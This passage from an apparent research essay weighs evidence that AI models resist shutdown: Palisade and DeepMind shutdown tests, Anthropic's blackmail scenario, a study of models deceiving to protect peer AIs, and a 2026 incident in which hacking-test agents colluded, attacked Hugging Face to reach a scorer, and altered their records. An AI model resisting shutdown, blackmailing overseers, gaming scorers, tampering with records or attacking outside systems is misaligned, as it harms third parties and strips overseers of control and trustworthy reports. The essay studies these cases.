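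The last row tests LeCun's point that the coffee robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. Gemini always complied with shutdown after finishing its work, and so did o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each. LeCun was right about these models and this task, but the result doesn't show that a system would comply during a task that lasts for years.

A model that resisted shutdown once in every 500 runs on average would still have about a 13% chance of complying in all 1,000 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a larger sample or a modified test might bring the resistance back. They also tried Palisade's firmer wordings in their test and found them less effective than their own wording, which told the model exactly how to comply.

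They concluded that the case was evidence of "accident risk", in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. They thought it was poor evidence that the models valued their own survival.

### Finishing the task or staying alive

One of Palisade's researchers replied that the two teams mostly agreed. Palisade also thought that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and said it had never claimed that the models had a general wish to survive. It disagreed that instructing models to prioritize shutdown fully solved the problem, since its own tests with that instruction hadn't eliminated resistance in every model.

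In its reply, Palisade also conceded a weakness in this kind of research. Anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that produces or removes a particular behavior, so readers need to know how hard the experimenters looked. Palisade said it had found the first case on about its second attempt.

Palisade had tested for a survival motive by telling models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would "never run again". Every model it tested resisted shutdown substantially more often after this warning. Gemini accepted being wiped in all 1,000 of DeepMind's runs. The two results are compatible, because a model that puts obedience first will comply whether or not it has a weaker preference for staying on. Palisade also thought the models had probably recognized its dramatic warning as fiction.

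A commenter on the Palisade post suspected that the models were acting as though a hidden grader were still watching, because developers train reasoning models by giving them problems and automatically rewarding correct answers. The commenter rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule, under which a model earned points for the shutdown once it had received the notice. The models avoided shutdown in only one of 400 runs, and in four of 400 when the instructions included a line much like Palisade's "never run again" warning. The commenter had adjusted the wording on two of the models, so these results probably make the rewrite look somewhat more effective than it is.

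A model that disables a shutdown to finish its math problems is behaving much like the coffee robot, so the lack of a survival drive doesn't count against the shutdown argument. The wording experiments challenge the argument's second step, that only the task counts, because instructions also influence these models and often outweigh the task.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In tests also from 2025, Anthropic threatened the model with replacement. In the best-known one, Claude 4 could read a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

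*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a summary in which Anthropic says that models from every major provider it tested, not just Claude, showed at least some willingness to commit acts such as blackmail or corporate espionage. Anthropic added that it knew of no instance of this in real use.

In one version, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal, and the emails described a replacement with the same goals as the current system. Most models still used blackmail. The shutdown argument doesn't predict this, because its third step, that shutdown lowers the chance of success, doesn't hold if a replacement would carry on the same work. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement, which would restore that step. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that allowed it. Anthropic suspected a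 mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

The obvious objection is that the story was contrived. A model given a scandal and a deadline in the same few emails may treat the scandal as the intended way to avoid the deadline, much as Gemini raised the possibility that its shutdown notice was a puzzle. Schlatter and his colleagues noted that, in Anthropic's tests, models showed more self-preservation when they wrote that the situation was real. This is some evidence against the objection, because the opposite would be more likely if the models had only been playing along with a test. Even so, the result applies to a model that has a secret, a deadline and no better option, and few real systems will be in that position.

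For people who expect humans to supervise AI systems, blackmail is a different problem from the missing fact in Gates's one-page memo. The supervisor will almost certainly notice the threat, but he is also the person who has to shut the system down, and the threat gives him a personal reason not to. Adding a second overseer with nothing to hide would help more than improving the monitoring.

In 2026, researchers at the University of California tested whether models would protect other AI systems. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the models used deception to try to stop people from shutting down another model. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models may be copying how people in their training data protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

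Neither explanation fits the shutdown argument, under which a coffee robot has a reason to save a second robot only if the second robot helps with the coffee. The study is therefore a reason to interpret all these tests cautiously, since a model can resist a shutdown without having worked out that staying on serves its goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

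Working at OpenAI's offices, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that it began when agents given tasks with no legitimate solution looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. The agents already had answers that looked right, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained improperly. They hoped to find out how the scorer worked on Hugging Face's systems.

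Breaking into Hugging Face was thus an instrumental subgoal, which the agents pursued without orders because it might help them pass. The investigators had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and that interest was the main motive for about 60. Sixty-six were also interested in gaining shared infrastructure or login credentials more generally, which resembles the acquisition of resources that Omohundro predicted in 2008. The investigators didn't check these labels carefully. The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't using one that read their records, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

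Some agents deliberately risked or ended their own runs to collect information for the others, so this was not shutdown avoidance. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its own chances were already close to zero and wrote "Sacrifice rational." Another called off an experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit. Both reasoned like the coffee robot, for which staying on is worth only as much as the coffee it can still deliver. Others wrote that they wanted to help their peers, even when doing so would not help their own task.

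One agent passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and far more budget left. These agents hadn't made the copies themselves, but the handover is a real example of Bostrom's point that the survival of any one copy may matter little.

The incident also tested the two main replies from 2022, though not on shutdown. Each agent's instructions specified one permitted way to solve its task. Many agents wrote that the user had not authorized the attack, and one refused to take part for that reason, but the others rarely changed what they did because of such doubts. A clear instruction had been enough for Gemini in a short test with a single conflict, but it wasn't enough for agents that worked for days on impossible tasks alongside hundreds of others doing the same.

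People noticed that something was wrong before the attack. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in an internal OpenAI system, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some of its tests and wiped the agents' earlier messages, then approved a restart on July 7. By the evening of July 8, agents had set up a new message board, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face. Switching agents off worked, but only after they had done the damage. Most of them stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

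The agents' interest in their own records resembles Gates's memo story. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but people also rely on those records. The prospect of an audit, which should discourage cheating, had given the agents a reason to tamper with the evidence.

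These results give little support to the researchers who expected other AI systems to keep watch. Agents could see one another cheating, but none tried to alert a human, and very few considered it. Nobody had assigned them to watch, so this is a weak test of a purpose-built monitor. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

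### What researchers made of the evidence

Gates sent the follow-up email three years before Palisade's first results, so it can't show whether the 2022 interviewees found the shutdown tests persuasive. Most of the recorded reactions to the tests come from people who were already working on or writing about AI risk.

The most detailed exchange took place in the comments on the DeepMind post. A commenter argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence and merely given explicit instructions more weight. On this view, a sentence about shutdown prevents only one kind of unwanted behavior. It wouldn't stop a model from reporting its user to the government, for example, and nobody can list every such action in advance.

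One of the DeepMind researchers replied that there were two possibilities. In the narrow one, a model resists because a shutdown would interrupt the task it has just received. In the general one, training has given the model a lasting tendency to preserve itself in any situation. The researcher thought Palisade's results showed only the narrow kind, and that developers could deal with it by telling models that obeying the user always comes first. The researcher instead feared a model with unlimited long-term goals that nobody had given it.

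The commenter thought the distinction mattered much less, because a system that works out in every session that staying on is useful will behave much like one with a permanent goal of staying on. That is a fair reading of the shutdown argument, which doesn't require the goal to be permanent. But the DeepMind researcher was right that people can correct the narrow kind more easily, if the system obeys the correction. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that it always will. The DeepMind researchers didn't claim that it would, and called clearer instructions "a sticking plaster, not a universal remedy".

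Palisade also said that the lack of strong explanations for such behavior was "not ideal", according to Jordan News' *Study Reveals Some AI Models Resist Shutdown*.

Thorstad, a skeptic about existential risk from AI, doesn't expect critics to deny that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones will. He rejects the further step that they will resist when their actions would lead to a catastrophe. He gives four reasons for not relying on Palisade's study:

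- No model had a task that could cause significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the trouble came from Grok 4, one model out of thirteen.
- DeepMind's clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the models it tested.

The first two objections are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from tests with unfinished math problems. The third is weaker, because codex-mini had also ignored a plain instruction in almost half of its tests. The fourth depends on someone knowing in advance which instruction a system will need.

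Thorstad's paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The attack harmed a real company, so it is evidence against the complaint that AI systems misbehave only in harmless tests. It doesn't address Thorstad's narrower point about shutdown. It also wouldn't settle the question the forecasters chose in 2023, which also requires an AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down.
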